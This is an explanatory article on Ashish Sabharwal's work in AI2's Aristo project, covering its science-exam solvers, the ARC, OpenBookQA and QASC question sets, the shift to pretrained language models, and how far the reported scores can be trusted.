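# Ashish Sabharwal and the Aristo project: teaching machines to pass school science exams

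## What was Aristo, and what did Sabharwal work on?

Aristo was a project of the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a non-profit research institute in Seattle, to build a computer system, also called Aristo, that answers school science exam questions in their original wording. The system consisted of several question-answering programs, which the team called solvers, and another program that combined the solvers' confidence scores for each answer option to choose an answer. Ashish Sabharwal, a computer scientist who joined AI2 in 2014, worked on the system's reasoning methods and co-wrote several of the question sets that the team used to test them.

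The idea for Aristo is older than AI2. Paul Allen, the Microsoft co-founder behind the institute, wanted a "Digital Aristotle", an "easy-to-use, all-encompassing knowledge storehouse". Clark, Etzioni and colleagues (2019), in *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams*, trace the project to a small pilot in 2003, which aimed to encode 70 pages of a chemistry textbook so that a program could answer the book's exercises. It worked, but people had to translate both the text and the questions into a formal language by hand. A bigger programme, Project Halo, then built tools that let subject experts enter knowledge faster, but it never managed to gather textbook knowledge reliably at scale and could not handle questions in ordinary English.

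When AI2 was created in 2013, the team started again under the name Aristo, which suggests Aristotle as a child. The new system had to take questions as written and acquire most of its knowledge automatically from text, with machine learning in a central role. The questions also became easier, moving from college science to primary school science.

### Why school exams

Clark and colleagues set exams against the Turing test, Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to count a machine as intelligent if its conversation passes for a person's. They object that the rules of that test are vague, that programs can win by fooling the judges, and that a pass-or-fail result gives no measure of progress. An exam gives a percentage. People outside AI write the questions, whereas most benchmarks for language programs come from the research community that builds the programs. New York State's standardized tests, the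 Regents exams, also come with a scale for pupils: the state counts 65% as meeting its standards and anything over 85% as meeting them with distinction. (The scale covers the whole exam, while the team scored Aristo only on multiple-choice questions without diagrams, so the comparison with pupils is loose.)

Answering the questions also takes everyday knowledge. In one 8th-grade question, pupils choose what happens to the particles in a block of iron when the block melts: they gain mass, contain less energy, move more rapidly or increase in volume. The relevant science is that particles move faster as they get hotter. But heat isn't mentioned in the question, so a pupil also has to know that melting iron involves heating it, and combine the two facts. Researchers call a question that requires combining two or more facts a multi-hop question. Much of Sabharwal's work on Aristo concerned such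 questions.

### Sabharwal's background and part in the project

Sabharwal took his doctorate at the University of Washington in 2005, spent five years at Cornell and over three at IBM Watson, and joined AI2 in mid-2014, according to an undated staff biography, AI2's *Ashish Sabharwal*. His field was combinatorial reasoning and discrete optimization, which typically involves searching a huge number of possible combinations of choices for one that obeys a set of rules, or for the best one that does. At IBM he belonged to the team that won in the SAT Competitions of 2011 to 2013. SAT here stands for satisfiability, the question of whether any combination obeys all the rules, not the American college test. At AI2 he moved to reasoning over semi-structured knowledge, meaning text broken up into table rows or short facts.

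The biography gives his title as Senior Research Scientist. The latest dated evidence of his affiliation is *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (Li, Svete and colleagues, June 2026), a theoretical paper on which algorithms language models can carry out efficiently. It lists him at AI2, without a job title.

Sabharwal's main Aristo papers all have someone else as first author. Peter Clark is first author of the 2016 description of the combined system, the 2018 paper that introduced the ARC question set and the 2019 report. Tushar Khot is first author of a 2015 paper about probabilistic logic, the 2017 paper on the TupleInference solver and the paper on the QASC question set. Daniel Khashabi, then at the University of Illinois, is first author of the 2016 paper on the TableILP solver, and Todor Mihaylov is first author of the paper on the OpenBookQA question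 set. The papers do not specify individual contributions, so credit for the results belongs to the teams. TableILP and TupleInference are the Aristo projects closest to Sabharwal's earlier work.

### Searching for sentences and counting words

The retrieval solver uses a search engine to choose among the answer options. It combines the question and each option into a query, then finds the best-scoring sentence that shares at least one content word with the question and at least one with the option. The engine's score for that sentence becomes the option's score, and the solver picks the option with the highest score. It searches 280 gigabytes of web pages (about 50 billion words) and about 80,000 sentences from study guides, textbooks and similar sources. For example, the solver correctly answers "microorganisms" when asked what may cause infections, because the collection contains the sentence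 "Products contaminated with microorganisms may cause infection."

The co-occurrence solver can do without such a sentence. It uses pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often two expressions appear near each other than chance predicts:

PMI(x, y) = log [ p(x, y) / ( p(x) p(y) ) ]

Here p(x) and p(y) are the probabilities of finding each expression in a stretch of text (ten words long, in Aristo's case), and p(x, y) is the probability of finding both in the same stretch. Suppose, for example, that "infection" appears in one stretch in 1,000 and "microorganisms" in one in 2,000. If the two words were unrelated, they would appear together in one stretch in two million. If they actually appear together in one in 100,000, the ratio is 20 and its natural logarithm is about 3.0. Now suppose "climate" also appears in one stretch in 1,000 but appears with "infection" in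 only one in two million, when one in a million would be expected by chance. The ratio is then 0.5 and the logarithm about −0.7. The solver calculates this logarithm for every pairing of a word or short phrase from the question with one from the answer option, and chooses the option with the highest average.

Both solvers depend on text that states the answer, or at least has the right words close together. That is often enough for primary-school science. On 129 multiple-choice questions from six years of 4th-grade Regents exams, the retrieval solver scored 58.5% and the co-occurrence solver 60.7%, compared with 25% for guessing.

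### TableILP: joining rows of tables

One of the Regents questions asks in which month New York State has its longest period of daylight. A web page might state the answer outright. Otherwise, one has to know that New York is in the northern hemisphere, that the longest day falls on the summer solstice, and that the northern summer solstice is in June. Khashabi, Khot and colleagues built TableILP to join facts like these (*Question Answering via Integer Programming over Semi-Structured Knowledge*, 2016). People designed 65 of its tables from study guides and practice questions and filled them partly by hand, for a total of about 5,000 rows. Four more tables held about 2,600 automatically extracted rows. One table pairs places with hemispheres, and another has columns for hemisphere, orbital event and month. Joining a row from each connects New York to June.

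The solver finds such joins by integer linear programming (ILP), a standard technique of discrete optimization. An ILP problem consists of variables that can take only whole values (here 0 or 1), linear inequalities that every solution must satisfy, and a weighted sum to maximize. A general-purpose program then searches for the best assignment of values. In TableILP, a variable might stand for a piece of the question, an answer option, a table cell or a link between two of these. Its value determines whether that item belongs to the "support graph", the set of connections that backs an answer. An average question produced about 1,000 variables and 4,400 inequalities, and took four seconds.

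TableILP scored 61.5% on the 129 questions, compared with 47.5% for the best earlier attempt at structured reasoning, which used Markov logic networks (logical rules with weights for how far to trust them). That difference is statistically significant, but TableILP's lead over the retrieval and co-occurrence solvers is not. Khashabi and colleagues calculate that on so few questions, a difference must be about 9 points to be significant at the 95% level. A better argument for the method is that it got different questions right. It correctly answered 27 of the 50 that the co-occurrence solver missed, and the three solvers together scored 69.0%. When the team restricted TableILP to one table row per question, its score fell to 51.0%, so combining rows mattered. But chains like the daylight one were rarer than the paper's opening example suggests. The average support graph used 2.3 rows from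 1.3 tables, so most of the combining put similar facts side by side.

Khashabi and colleagues also replaced the wrong options with words that often turn up in web searches for the question, so that the daylight question offered "eastern", "history" and "years" beside "June". A person would find the altered questions easier. The co-occurrence solver lost a third of its score, retrieval a fifth and TableILP an eighth. But the test used development questions, which the team had in mind when designing the tables. TableILP scored 85.0% on them before the change, compared with 61.5% on unseen questions, so the result probably overstates TableILP's robustness.

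### TupleInference: the Moon example

Hand-designed tables are slow to build and cover little. In *Answering Complex Questions Using Open Information Extraction*, Khot, Sabharwal and Clark (2017) kept the optimization but replaced the tables with tuples, which are short facts of the form (subject; predicate; object) that a program extracts from ordinary sentences. Their example is a multiple-choice question about which object in the solar system reflects light and is a satellite of one planet, with Earth, Mercury, the Sun and the Moon as the options.

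The solver, TupleInference, first collects up to 50 relevant tuples from a stored collection and up to 50 more from sentences it retrieves when it gets the question. For the Moon, these might include (Moon; reflects; light), (Moon; is; satellite) and (Moon; orbits; around one planet). The nodes of the graph are the question's terms, the four options, and the fields of each tuple. Edges connect question terms to tuple fields and tuple fields to options, and each edge's weight is the share of words that match. If a field read "large natural satellite", its edge to the question term "satellite" would have a weight of one third.

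A set of constraints then rules out bad graphs:

- The graph contains exactly one answer option.
- Every tuple in it must link to some question term and to the option, and must use its subject.
- There are caps on the number of tuples and on the number of links per node, so that a heap of weak matches cannot win.
- If a tuple's predicate matches the question, its subject must match something earlier in the question and its object something later. This blocks (Planet; orbit; Sun) from supporting an answer about an object that orbits a planet.

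Among the graphs that remain, the solver looks for the one with the highest value of

Σ c(q)·x(q) + Σ c(t)·x(t) + Σ c(e)·x(e)

where q runs over question terms, t over tuples and e over edges, and each x is 1 if the item is in the graph and 0 if not. The coefficient c(q) is larger for scientific terms, for terms late in the question (which tend to carry the point of it) and for terms that few of the collected tuples contain. The coefficient c(t) is negative, so each tuple costs something, and costs less the more words it shares with the question and options. The coefficient c(e) is the weight of the edge.

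For each answer option, the solver finds the best graph that includes it, then chooses the option with the highest total. In an example with invented values, each question term and each edge adds 1, and each tuple subtracts 0.7. A tuple that connects one question term to the Moon adds 1 + 1 + 1 − 0.7 = 2.3. Three such tuples, for reflecting light, being a satellite and orbiting one planet, give the Moon 6.9. If the only useful tuple for Earth is (Earth; reflects; light), Earth gets 2.3, so the solver chooses the Moon.

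TupleInference requires every tuple to connect to both the question and an answer option, so it can combine parallel evidence but cannot chain one fact to another. Khot and colleagues state this limit and leave it as an open problem. In the iron question, a tuple about hot particles moving faster could support the right option, since it shares "particles" with the question and "move" with the option. The fact that melting involves heat doesn't connect to any of the options, so the solver has to leave it out of the graph. The solver could therefore answer correctly without using the step that makes this a multi-hop question.

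Khot and colleagues tested the solvers on larger question sets than the Regents exams alone:

| Solver | 4th grade, 1,304 questions (%) | 8th grade, 282 questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TableILP with its curated tables | 39.9 | 34.1 |
| TupleInference with automatic tuples | 51.7 | 51.6 |
| Retrieval | 52.0 | 52.8 |
| Retrieval + TableILP | 53.3 | 54.5 |
| Retrieval + TupleInference | 55.3 | 55.1 |

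TableILP did badly on questions other than the Regents questions its tables were built for. On the Regents questions, TupleInference matched TableILP, scoring 61.4%, when it used the curated tables as well as its own tuples. On the two larger question sets, it beat TableILP by a wide margin using only automatically extracted tuples. But plain sentence search did as well as TupleInference alone, and combining the two raised the score by two or three points.

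The errors show why. TupleInference chose carbon dioxide as the gas that people need to breathe because of the tuple (humans; breathe out; carbon dioxide). It missed a question on separating salt from water that retrieval got right, because the sentence with the answer was an instruction and the extraction program could not turn it into a tuple. It could not handle a question about what happens to deer after someone cuts down their forest, because it had no way to represent a situation and work out how it would change.

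### Scores before language models

The team combined the solvers using logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of scores into a probability and learns the weights from questions with known answers. Clark, Etzioni and colleagues (2016) reported in *Combining Retrieval, Statistics, and Inference to Answer Elementary Science Questions* that the whole system scored 71.3% on the 4th-grade Regents questions, more than any single solver.

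None of the solvers described so far used a pretrained language model, a neural network that first learns to predict words in a large body of text, such as a missing word in a sentence. Developers then usually adapt the model to a task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples of the task, here exam questions with their answers.

Aristo scored 36.4% in 2014, 58.1% in 2015, 63.1% in 2016, 72.2% in 2017 and 73.1% in 2018 on the 8th-grade Regents questions, which the team kept hidden during development. The test set had 119 questions, so the gain from 2017 to 2018 was about one more correct answer.

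## What could machines not do in 2018?

A sentence search can answer some exam questions but not others, so a team can raise its score by improving the search without making progress on the rest. In 2018 Sabharwal and his colleagues published two question sets meant to isolate the questions that search can't answer: ARC, made of real exam questions, and OpenBookQA, made of new ones. The published test results showed that programs of the time did badly on both. Newer language models have since done better, so those results reflect the methods of 2018, not what machines can do now.

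### ARC: questions that two simple programs got wrong

The AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC) consists of 7,787 multiple-choice questions without diagrams. Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018), in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, took them from tests for pupils aged about 8 to 13, including the Regents exams, though about two thirds came from a single unnamed partner. (François Chollet's ARC, a set of abstract puzzles that he introduced in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), is a different benchmark.)

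The team ran the retrieval solver and the co-occurrence solver on every question. The 2,590 questions that both solvers got wrong became the Challenge Set, and the other 5,197 became the Easy Set.

One of the Easy questions asks which property of air a barometer measures: speed, pressure, humidity or temperature. The retrieval solver finds sentences such as "Air pressure is measured with a barometer", and the co-occurrence solver finds that "barometer" and "pressure" appear together unusually often. Either result was enough to keep the question out of the Challenge Set. One question in the Challenge Set asks which property of a mineral can be determined just by looking at it: luster, mass, weight or hardness. The web collection had no sentence saying that looking at a mineral reveals its luster, and "mineral" appears unusually often near the wrong answers "hardness" and "mass". Answering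 correctly requires knowing that luster is the way a surface shines, and that shine is visible.

"Challenge" therefore means hard for these two programs, not necessarily for pupils. Eighth-grade questions make up 41% of each set, and the other grades are distributed similarly.

Clark and colleagues then tested other programs, including two neural networks adapted from different tasks. DGEM predicts whether one sentence implies another. The team combined the question with each answer option to form a statement, retrieved related sentences, and used DGEM to estimate how well they supported the statement. BiDAF picks out the stretch of a passage that answers a question, and the team chose the option that overlapped most with that stretch.

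| Program | Challenge Set (%) | Easy Set (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25.02 | 25.02 |
| Retrieval, with a new text collection | 20.26 | 62.55 |
| TupleInference | 23.83 | 60.81 |
| BiDAF | 26.54 | 50.11 |
| TableILP | 26.97 | 36.15 |
| DGEM | 27.11 | 58.97 |

None of the programs did significantly better than guessing on the Challenge test, although most scored between 50% and 63% on the Easy Set. The Challenge test had 1,172 questions, which gives a margin of error of 2.5 points either way.

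### Was the answer in the text?

The new text collection in the table is the ARC Corpus, which AI2 released with the questions. It has 14 million sentences, mostly from web searches on 80 school science topics. Clark and colleagues checked it against a random sample of Challenge questions and judged that it mentioned relevant knowledge for about 95% of them. They concluded that missing text was not the main obstacle. The programs had trouble finding the right sentences and combining them.

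One of the paper's example questions is what will prompt an animal's fight-or-flight response, and the correct answer is competition for food. Few sentences in the corpus link the two directly, but some describe competition as a threat to a species, and others explain that a threat sets off the response. In principle, a program could combine these sentences, but it would have to generalize from wild goats competing with livestock for grazing to animals competing for food. The standard for counting a sentence as "relevant" is therefore generous. The check for relevant sentences was also informal, and the paper does not give the size of the sample.

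*A Systematic Classification of Knowledge, Reasoning, and Context within the ARC Dataset* (Boratko, Padigela and colleagues, 2018) provides better evidence, because people did the searching. Annotators typed their own queries into a search engine for the ARC Corpus and marked the sentences that helped answer a question. The researchers gave these sentences to DrQA, an existing program that looks for answers in text. On 47 questions, DrQA got 7 right with the results of an ordinary search and 27 right with the sentences the annotators had marked.

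So the corpus did contain usable text that a simple search missed. But the annotators did part of the reasoning as well as the searching. One typed "metals are solid at room temperatures", a query that would occur only to someone who had already worked out what the question depended on. It is also unclear whether the 47 questions were hard. Boratko and colleagues do not say which set they came from, and a later paper by several of the same researchers places them in the Easy Set.

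*Answering Science Exam Questions Using Query Reformulation with Background Knowledge* (Musa, Wang and colleagues, 2018) found that a small change to the search also helped. For DGEM, AI2 had pooled the search results for all the answer options and kept the eight sentences with the highest search scores, so the network could receive no evidence for an option whose sentences scored low. Musa and colleagues instead kept the best two sentences for each option, usually also eight in total. With the same queries, search engine and neural network (a different one from DGEM), this raised their score on the Challenge Set from 25.1% to 31.6%. Some of the chance-level performance therefore came from how the search results were selected, not from reasoning.

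### What the filter did to the scores

Pooling hurt performance more on the Challenge Set because AI2 included only questions on which the retrieval solver's top-scoring option was wrong. A program that starts with a similar search and keeps the highest-scoring sentences will tend to collect evidence for the same wrong options. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that nearly all their programs except TableILP started with this kind of search, and that this partly explains the results.

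Suppose a program makes the same choice as the retrieval solver on 40% of Challenge questions. It gets all of those wrong, so it must get about 42% of the others right to score 25% overall. A score of 25% on the Challenge Set can therefore hide some real ability. With the ARC Corpus, the retrieval solver scored 20.26%, significantly below guessing, probably because the new collection contained text that favoured some of the same wrong options as the old one.

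The filter also raised scores on the Easy Set, which contains every question that a simple solver got right. Combining the two sets removes both effects. Weighted by the number of test questions, the scores in the table average 48.6% for retrieval with the ARC Corpus, 48.6% for TupleInference, 48.4% for DGEM, 42.3% for BiDAF and 33.1% for TableILP. The finding that these programs were no better than chance on hard questions therefore depends heavily on the filter, but even with the sets combined, none of the more elaborate programs beat a sentence search.

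The chance-level scores did not last long. By 18 November 2018, the best Challenge score on the public leaderboard was 42.3%, from a program that fine-tuned a pretrained language model. The gap between the two sets also depends on the test format. Borchmann (2024), in *In Case You Missed It*, found that for newer models the gap came mostly from scoring each answer option without showing the model the others.

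It was also unclear what kind of reasoning, if any, the Challenge questions required. Clark and colleagues sorted 100 of them into types such as multi-hop reasoning, comparison and analogy, giving an example of each type but no definitions. Boratko and colleagues wrote definitions and had at least three people label each of 192 Challenge questions. The annotators agreed unanimously on the main type of knowledge for 64 questions, but on the main type of reasoning for only 27. They never agreed unanimously on multi-hop reasoning, though they had been instructed to prefer most of the other labels where those applied.

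One of their examples suggests that clearer definitions would not be enough, because the number of steps depends on the available text as well as on the question. The question is how giant redwood trees change energy from one form to another. If a program finds a sentence stating that trees change solar energy into chemical energy, it only has to match the words. If it finds a sentence about plants instead, it also needs the fact that trees are plants, which makes the question multi-hop.

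### OpenBookQA: a science fact plus common knowledge

OpenBookQA fixes part of that text in advance. It is modeled on open-book exams, in which pupils may consult a textbook but have to apply it to new cases. For *Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?* (2018), Mihaylov, Clark and colleagues assembled a "book" of 1,326 elementary science facts and paid online workers to write questions about them. Each question was supposed to require one fact from the book and some common knowledge not in it.

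One question asks which of four things would let the most heat travel through: a new pair of jeans, a steel spoon in a cafeteria, a cotton candy at a store or a Calvin Klein cotton hat. The book contains the fact that metal is a thermal conductor, but "metal" isn't one of the options. To choose the spoon, a program must combine that fact with the knowledge that steel is a metal and that heat travels through a thermal conductor.

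The questions went through several stages:

1. A worker saw a random fact from the book and thought of a second, everyday fact that would combine with it to give a new statement.
2. The worker turned the statement into a question with one right and three wrong options. Software rejected options that contained negations or differed too much in length.
3. The retrieval solver and a word-association solver tried the question. If either got it right, or if the top three retrieved sentences were enough to answer it, the worker had to edit the question and try again.
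4. Five other workers answered the question, and it stayed in only if at least four got it right. This step removed 2,183 of 8,140 questions and left 5,957.
5. Software shuffled the options. The writers had put the right answer first in 69% of the questions, so a program could otherwise have done well by always choosing A.

An expert also checked the 500 questions for development and the 500 for the final test.

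Mihaylov and colleagues estimated human performance at about 92% by taking the accuracy of the answers from step 4 and subtracting three points as a safety margin. This is a little circular, since the same answers decided which questions stayed in. But they also collected fresh answers to 100 questions from each part of the set, and people got between 88.6% and 91.6% right, so the estimate can't be far off.

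Existing science solvers, which had no training on these questions, scored between 17.9% (TupleInference) and 24.4% (DGEM), compared with 25% for guessing. As with the Challenge Set, the question writers had removed any question the retrieval solver could answer, so these scores have the same weakness.

### Answering without the question

The team also trained some small neural networks on OpenBookQA itself. One was given only the answer options, without the question. It estimated separately how likely each option was to be the right answer to *some* science question, and it scored 49.6%. Another, also without the question, chose the option least like the other three and scored 50.2%. A third network was given the question as well as the options, and it also scored 50.2%.

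The cause lies in how people write multiple-choice questions. They start with the right answer and then invent three wrong ones, which often resemble each other or don't sound like science. One question reads "Magma contains", with the options "particles of iron", "Loads of leaves", "Soda" and "Silly Putty". A reader can guess the answer without knowing what magma is. The checks in steps 2 and 3 missed this problem because they tested only for negations, uneven lengths, and answers that the two existing solvers could find. A network trained on thousands of such questions can learn writers' habits that those solvers could not.

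Guessing scores 25%, but a program can score about 50% without using any science facts or even the question itself. So only the part of a score above 50% is much evidence that a program uses either.

### Supplying the facts

To find out what held the programs back, Mihaylov and colleagues gave a trained network some of the knowledge it needed. In one test, they gave it the science fact that the question's writer had started from. In another, they also gave it the writer's second fact.

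| What the trained network received | Test score (%) |
|---|---|
| Answer options only, each scored separately | 49.6 |
| Answer options only, compared with each other | 50.2 |
| Question and options | 50.2 |
| Question, options and science fact | 55.8 |
| Question, options and both facts | 76.9 |

These tests are meant to separate failures to find facts from failures to combine them. Given only the science fact, the network still lacks the common knowledge that connects that fact to an answer. Given both facts, it should have nothing left to find, so any remaining errors should come from failing to combine them. On this reading, the missing second fact accounts for 21 points, and poor combination accounts for most of the 15 points between 76.9% and human performance.

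The size of the reasoning gap is uncertain because the second facts were poor. Mihaylov and colleagues describe them as often incomplete, over-complete or only distantly related to the question. These faults push the score in opposite directions, and nobody counted how often each occurred. For a question about which of four items is not a layer of the Earth, the writer's second fact was "the last layer is the outer core", which hardly helps. When the network gets such a question wrong, it may have had nothing useful to combine. Another question asks what frilled sharks and angler fish are known as, given that they live far beneath the surface. The writer's second fact gives the two fish as examples of deep sea animals, which is the answer, so the network can get the question right without combining anything.

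Khot, Sabharwal and Clark (2019), in *What's Missing*, had the same problem when they asked workers to write the missing facts. Many workers restated the science fact or went straight from the question to the answer, so the researchers instead asked for a key phrase from the science fact and its relation to the answer (the spoon is "made of" metal, for example). They then built a program that identifies the key phrase and searches a database of everyday facts and the ARC Corpus for links between it and each option. The program scored 59.4% when it was given the science fact but had to find the rest itself, compared with 55.8% for the best earlier model under the same conditions. This suggests that finding the second fact was hard even for a program that had a rough target for its search. But some of the gap to 76.9% may come from second facts that revealed the answer.

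The science fact wasn't always necessary either. Mihaylov and colleagues examined 100 training questions and found that 21 did not need it. One of these asks what clouds are like on a rainy day: low, white, small or gray. The writer had started from the fact that clouds produce rain, but anyone who has seen rain clouds can answer without it. The remaining questions needed an average of 1.16 additional facts, by the team's count. In *QASC*, Khot, Clark and colleagues (2019) objected that OpenBookQA does not specify how many extra facts a question needs or whether any text collection contains them. They designed their own question set to record both.

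## What changed when Aristo adopted pretrained language models?

In 2019 Aristo correctly answered 109 of the 119 hidden 8th-grade Regents questions (91.6%), up from 87 questions a year earlier. Most of the gain came from new solvers built on pretrained language models, one of which got 105 right on its own. That same year Sabharwal and his colleagues published QASC, a set of questions that each require two facts. The best model they tried scored 73.2% on it, compared with 93% for people.

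### How the new solvers chose an answer

AristoBERT uses BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. AristoRoBERTa uses RoBERTa, a version of BERT that Facebook trained on much more text. Clark and colleagues use both models in the same way. For each answer option, the solver retrieves up to ten sentences from Aristo's text collection. It joins these sentences, the question and the option, with markers between them, and feeds the combined text to the network, which outputs a score for the option.

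A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(s(i)) / Σ exp(s(j))

Here s(i) is the score of option i, and the sum runs over all the options. Suppose the four options in the question about melting iron have invented scores of 0, 1, 3 and 0, with 3 for "move more rapidly". The exponentials are 1, 2.7, 20.1 and 1, so the right option has a probability of 20.1/24.8, or 81%. Fine-tuning adjusts the network to reduce the negative logarithm of that probability. The negative logarithm is about 0.21 here and would be zero if the probability were 100%. The network processes each option separately, so only the final scores are compared.

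The language models have no rule like the one that made TupleInference leave out the link between melting and heat. A model may have learned that link in pretraining, and could then use it even if no retrieved sentence mentions it. But people can't trace the network's steps as they could with a support graph, or easily tell how much it relied on the retrieved sentences.

The team had too few science questions to train the models on those alone, so it fine-tuned them in two stages. The first stage used RACE, a set of 87,866 training questions about short passages, taken from English exams for Chinese pupils. RACE has little to do with science, but it trains a model to choose an answer based on a text. The second stage used about 9,000 science questions, more than half of them from OpenBookQA and the rest from ARC and the 12th-grade Regents exams. AristoBERT combines three variants of BERT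 fine-tuned in both stages. AristoRoBERTa combines two models, one of which was fine-tuned without RACE.

Aristo still had its older solvers, and their scores were on different scales: a search engine's score for a sentence means something quite different from an average of logarithms. The team therefore used logistic regression twice. The first step takes each solver separately and converts its scores into estimates of how likely each option is to be right. The second step combines these estimates:

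confidence(i) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + Σ w(k)·c(k, i))))

where c(k, i) is solver k's estimate for option i, w(k) is the weight that solver has earned on the training questions, and b is a constant. Aristo picks the option with the highest confidence.

### How much each part contributed

| Solver | 8th-grade Regents, 119 questions (%) | 12th-grade Regents, 632 questions (%) | ARC Challenge Set, 1,172 questions (%) |
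|---|---|---|---|
| TupleInference | 61.4 | 35.4 | 23.7 |
| AristoRoBERTa | 88.2 | 82.3 | 64.6 |
| Full Aristo | 91.6 | 83.5 | 64.3 |

AristoRoBERTa's lead over TupleInference grows as the questions get harder, from 27 points in 8th grade to 47 in 12th. It also got nearly two thirds of the Challenge Set right, where no program had done significantly better than guessing in early 2018.

Combining the solvers added about three points in 8th grade, one in 12th grade and nothing on the Challenge Set. The three-point gain can't all be credited to the older solvers, because the combination also includes AristoBERT. It also amounts to only four questions. Even if the full system kept all of AristoRoBERTa's right answers and added four, a difference that one-sided would occur by chance one time in eight if the two systems were equally good. On the Challenge Set, the retrieval and co-occurrence solvers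 could hardly have helped, since AI2 had built the set from questions that both got wrong.

### What the 90% claim covered

AI2 (2019) announced the result in its newsletter under the heading "Aristo Aces 8th-Grade Science" and described it as the conclusion of the project's work on school science exams. The newsletter mentions that the exam was multiple-choice, but not that the team left out every question with a diagram, which Clark and colleagues state in the first paragraphs of their report.

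The omission matters because multiple-choice questions without diagrams make up only about a quarter of the 8th-grade exam. Most of the others have a diagram, ask for a written answer, or both. Over thirteen years, the exams contained 482 questions that required a written answer, and only 38 of those had no diagram. A pupil who answered only the kind of question Aristo was scored on would fail. Laboratory work also counts for about 40% of the state's overall mark.

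The test was also small. Aristo answered 109 of 119 questions correctly, so the standard error is √(0.916 × 0.084 / 119), or about 2.5 points, and the margin of error is roughly 5 points either way. Two more mistakes would have put Aristo just under 90%. The jump from 73.1% the year before is far too large to be chance, but the test was too small to establish whether Aristo's accuracy on such questions is above 90% or a little below.

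Aristo's results on newer exams are better evidence. The team tested it on the exams from 2017 to 2019, which did not exist when the project began and were not in its question sets. Aristo scored 93.3% on the 8th-grade questions and averaged 92.8% on the 4th-grade ones. Three exams contain only a few dozen questions of the kind Aristo was tested on, so these scores are no more precise than the first, but they make it unlikely that the team had simply tuned the system to its old test.

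Clark and colleagues also compare the result with 2016, when the best system scored 59.3% on an 8th-grade science challenge that used a different set of questions. In *Moving Beyond the Turing Test with the Allen AI Science Challenge*, Schoenick, Clark and colleagues (2016) describe this challenge, a public contest run by AI2 with 780 teams and a final test of 2,583 questions licensed from private companies. The winner, Chaim Linhart, combined search scores with clues such as answer length, and estimated that search alone could reach 55%. Aristo scored 63.1% on the Regents questions in 2016, so its gain on those questions is about 28 points, compared with the 32-point difference from the contest score.

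AristoRoBERTa scored above 80% on the Regents questions using a search engine and a language model, without a separate reasoning component. All three prizewinners had thought that a score of 80% or more would require deeper reasoning with scientific knowledge.

### QASC: two facts and a missing link

QASC (Question Answering via Sentence Composition) has 9,980 questions, each with eight options and two recorded facts that together give the answer. One question is what differential heating of air (some of the air getting warmer than the rest) can be harnessed for. The options include electricity production, erosion prevention and the transfer of electrons. The two facts are that differential heating of air produces wind and that wind is used for producing electricity.

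The difficulty is that "wind" appears in neither the question nor the answer. In general, the facts combine like this:

r₁(x, y) and r₂(y, z) imply r(x, z)

In the example, x is differential heating, y is wind and z is electricity production. The relation r₁ is "produces", r₂ is "used for" and r is "harnessed for". The question gives x and r, and the options give candidates for z. A program must come up with y, r₁ and r₂ itself.

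Khot and colleagues contrast this with a clumsier question about what something produced by differential heating of air can be used for. Both relations are explicit in that version, so a program can search first for what the heating produces and then for what that thing is used for. They found both relations spelled out in 47 of 50 questions from HotpotQA, an earlier multi-hop question set based on Wikipedia, but in only 2 of the 39 sampled QASC questions that needed both facts.

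To write a question, an online worker started with one of 928 science facts and searched a collection of 17 million sentences for a second fact to go with it. The worker combined the two into a new statement that left out the word linking them, then turned that statement into a question. Software checked that the linking word was still absent. For example, from "pesticides cause pollution" and "air pollution harms animals", a worker could ask what can harm animals and give "pesticides" as the answer. The answer could not be "pollution", because that word links the two facts.

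These checks did not always work. When the team examined 50 finished questions, 7 needed only one fact and another 4 used neither of the recorded facts. If the share that did not need both facts, 11 in 50, holds for the whole set, a program that got all such questions right and guessed the rest would score about 32%.

### Searching twice

An ordinary search for the question plus "electricity production" is likely to find sentences about the heating of air or about electricity, but not necessarily the ones that connect them. Khot and colleagues' remedy was to search a second time, using new words from the first set of results:

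1. Search for the question plus one answer option, and keep the 20 best sentences. One might be "Differential heating of air produces wind."
2. For each of these, search for up to four more sentences. Each must contain a word that the first sentence introduced ("wind") and a word from the original query that the first sentence lacked ("electricity").
3. Discard pairs that fail to link the question with the option, rank the others by the sum of their search scores, and keep the top ten different sentences.

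The ten sentences found by the double search included both recorded facts for 44.4% of questions, compared with 2.9% for a single search. They included at least one of the two for 69.9%, compared with 42.0%. A program doesn't always need those exact sentences, since others may contain the same information, but BERT's score on the final test also rose, from 53.2% with sentences from the single search to 67.0% with sentences from the double search.

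More text did not always help. When the team added the ARC Corpus, the single-search score rose from 53.2% to 57.0%, presumably because the larger collection was more likely to contain a sentence that answered the question on its own. The double-search score fell from 67.0% to 58.3%, because a noisier collection makes the second search more likely to go wrong.

### Wrong answers chosen with BERT's help

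In the first version of QASC, each question had only four options, and the workers had written the wrong ones. After fine-tuning, BERT scored 63.3% on the development questions without retrieved text and 86.4% with text from the double search. The team considered this version nearly solved, so it replaced or added to the workers' wrong options.

The new distractors were right answers to other questions. The team took them from questions based on very different facts, so that they were unlikely to be right here, and matched them roughly for length. They then used BERT to remove the easy distractors, leaving about 30 per question. Two fine-tuned BERT models scored these, and the team kept the ones that most often scored higher than the right answer. For the development and test questions, three workers also looked for distractors that were actually correct, and the team removed any that at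 least one worker accepted.

BERT's development score fell to 72.9%. The extra options account for little of this, because with eight options and randomly chosen distractors it still scored 83.3%. (The final set also brought back some questions that the team had earlier rejected, so the comparison is not on exactly the same questions.)

Reusing correct answers also removed most of the clues that question writers' habits had left in OpenBookQA. The odd-one-out network, which does not use the question, scored 50.2% on OpenBookQA but 18.0% on QASC, where random guessing gives 12.5%.

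But the method has the same weakness as the filter used to build the ARC Challenge Set. The team chose distractors that BERT models rated as likely answers, then used BERT models to measure how hard the questions were. The best of these, a BERT variant with extra fine-tuning on RACE and science questions, scored 73.2% on the test. Some of the 20-point gap between that score and human performance therefore reflects mistakes peculiar to BERT, which a different model might not make.

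### Later scores

The gap closed quickly. *UnifiedQA* (Khashabi, Min and colleagues, 2020), which Sabharwal co-wrote, reported 89.6% on the QASC test, compared with the best earlier published score of 85.2%. The UnifiedQA model starts from T5, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) that produces its answer as text. The team trained it on eight question sets in four formats: multiple choice, yes/no, answers copied from a passage, and answers in free wording. Unlike AristoRoBERTa, it receives all the answer options at once.

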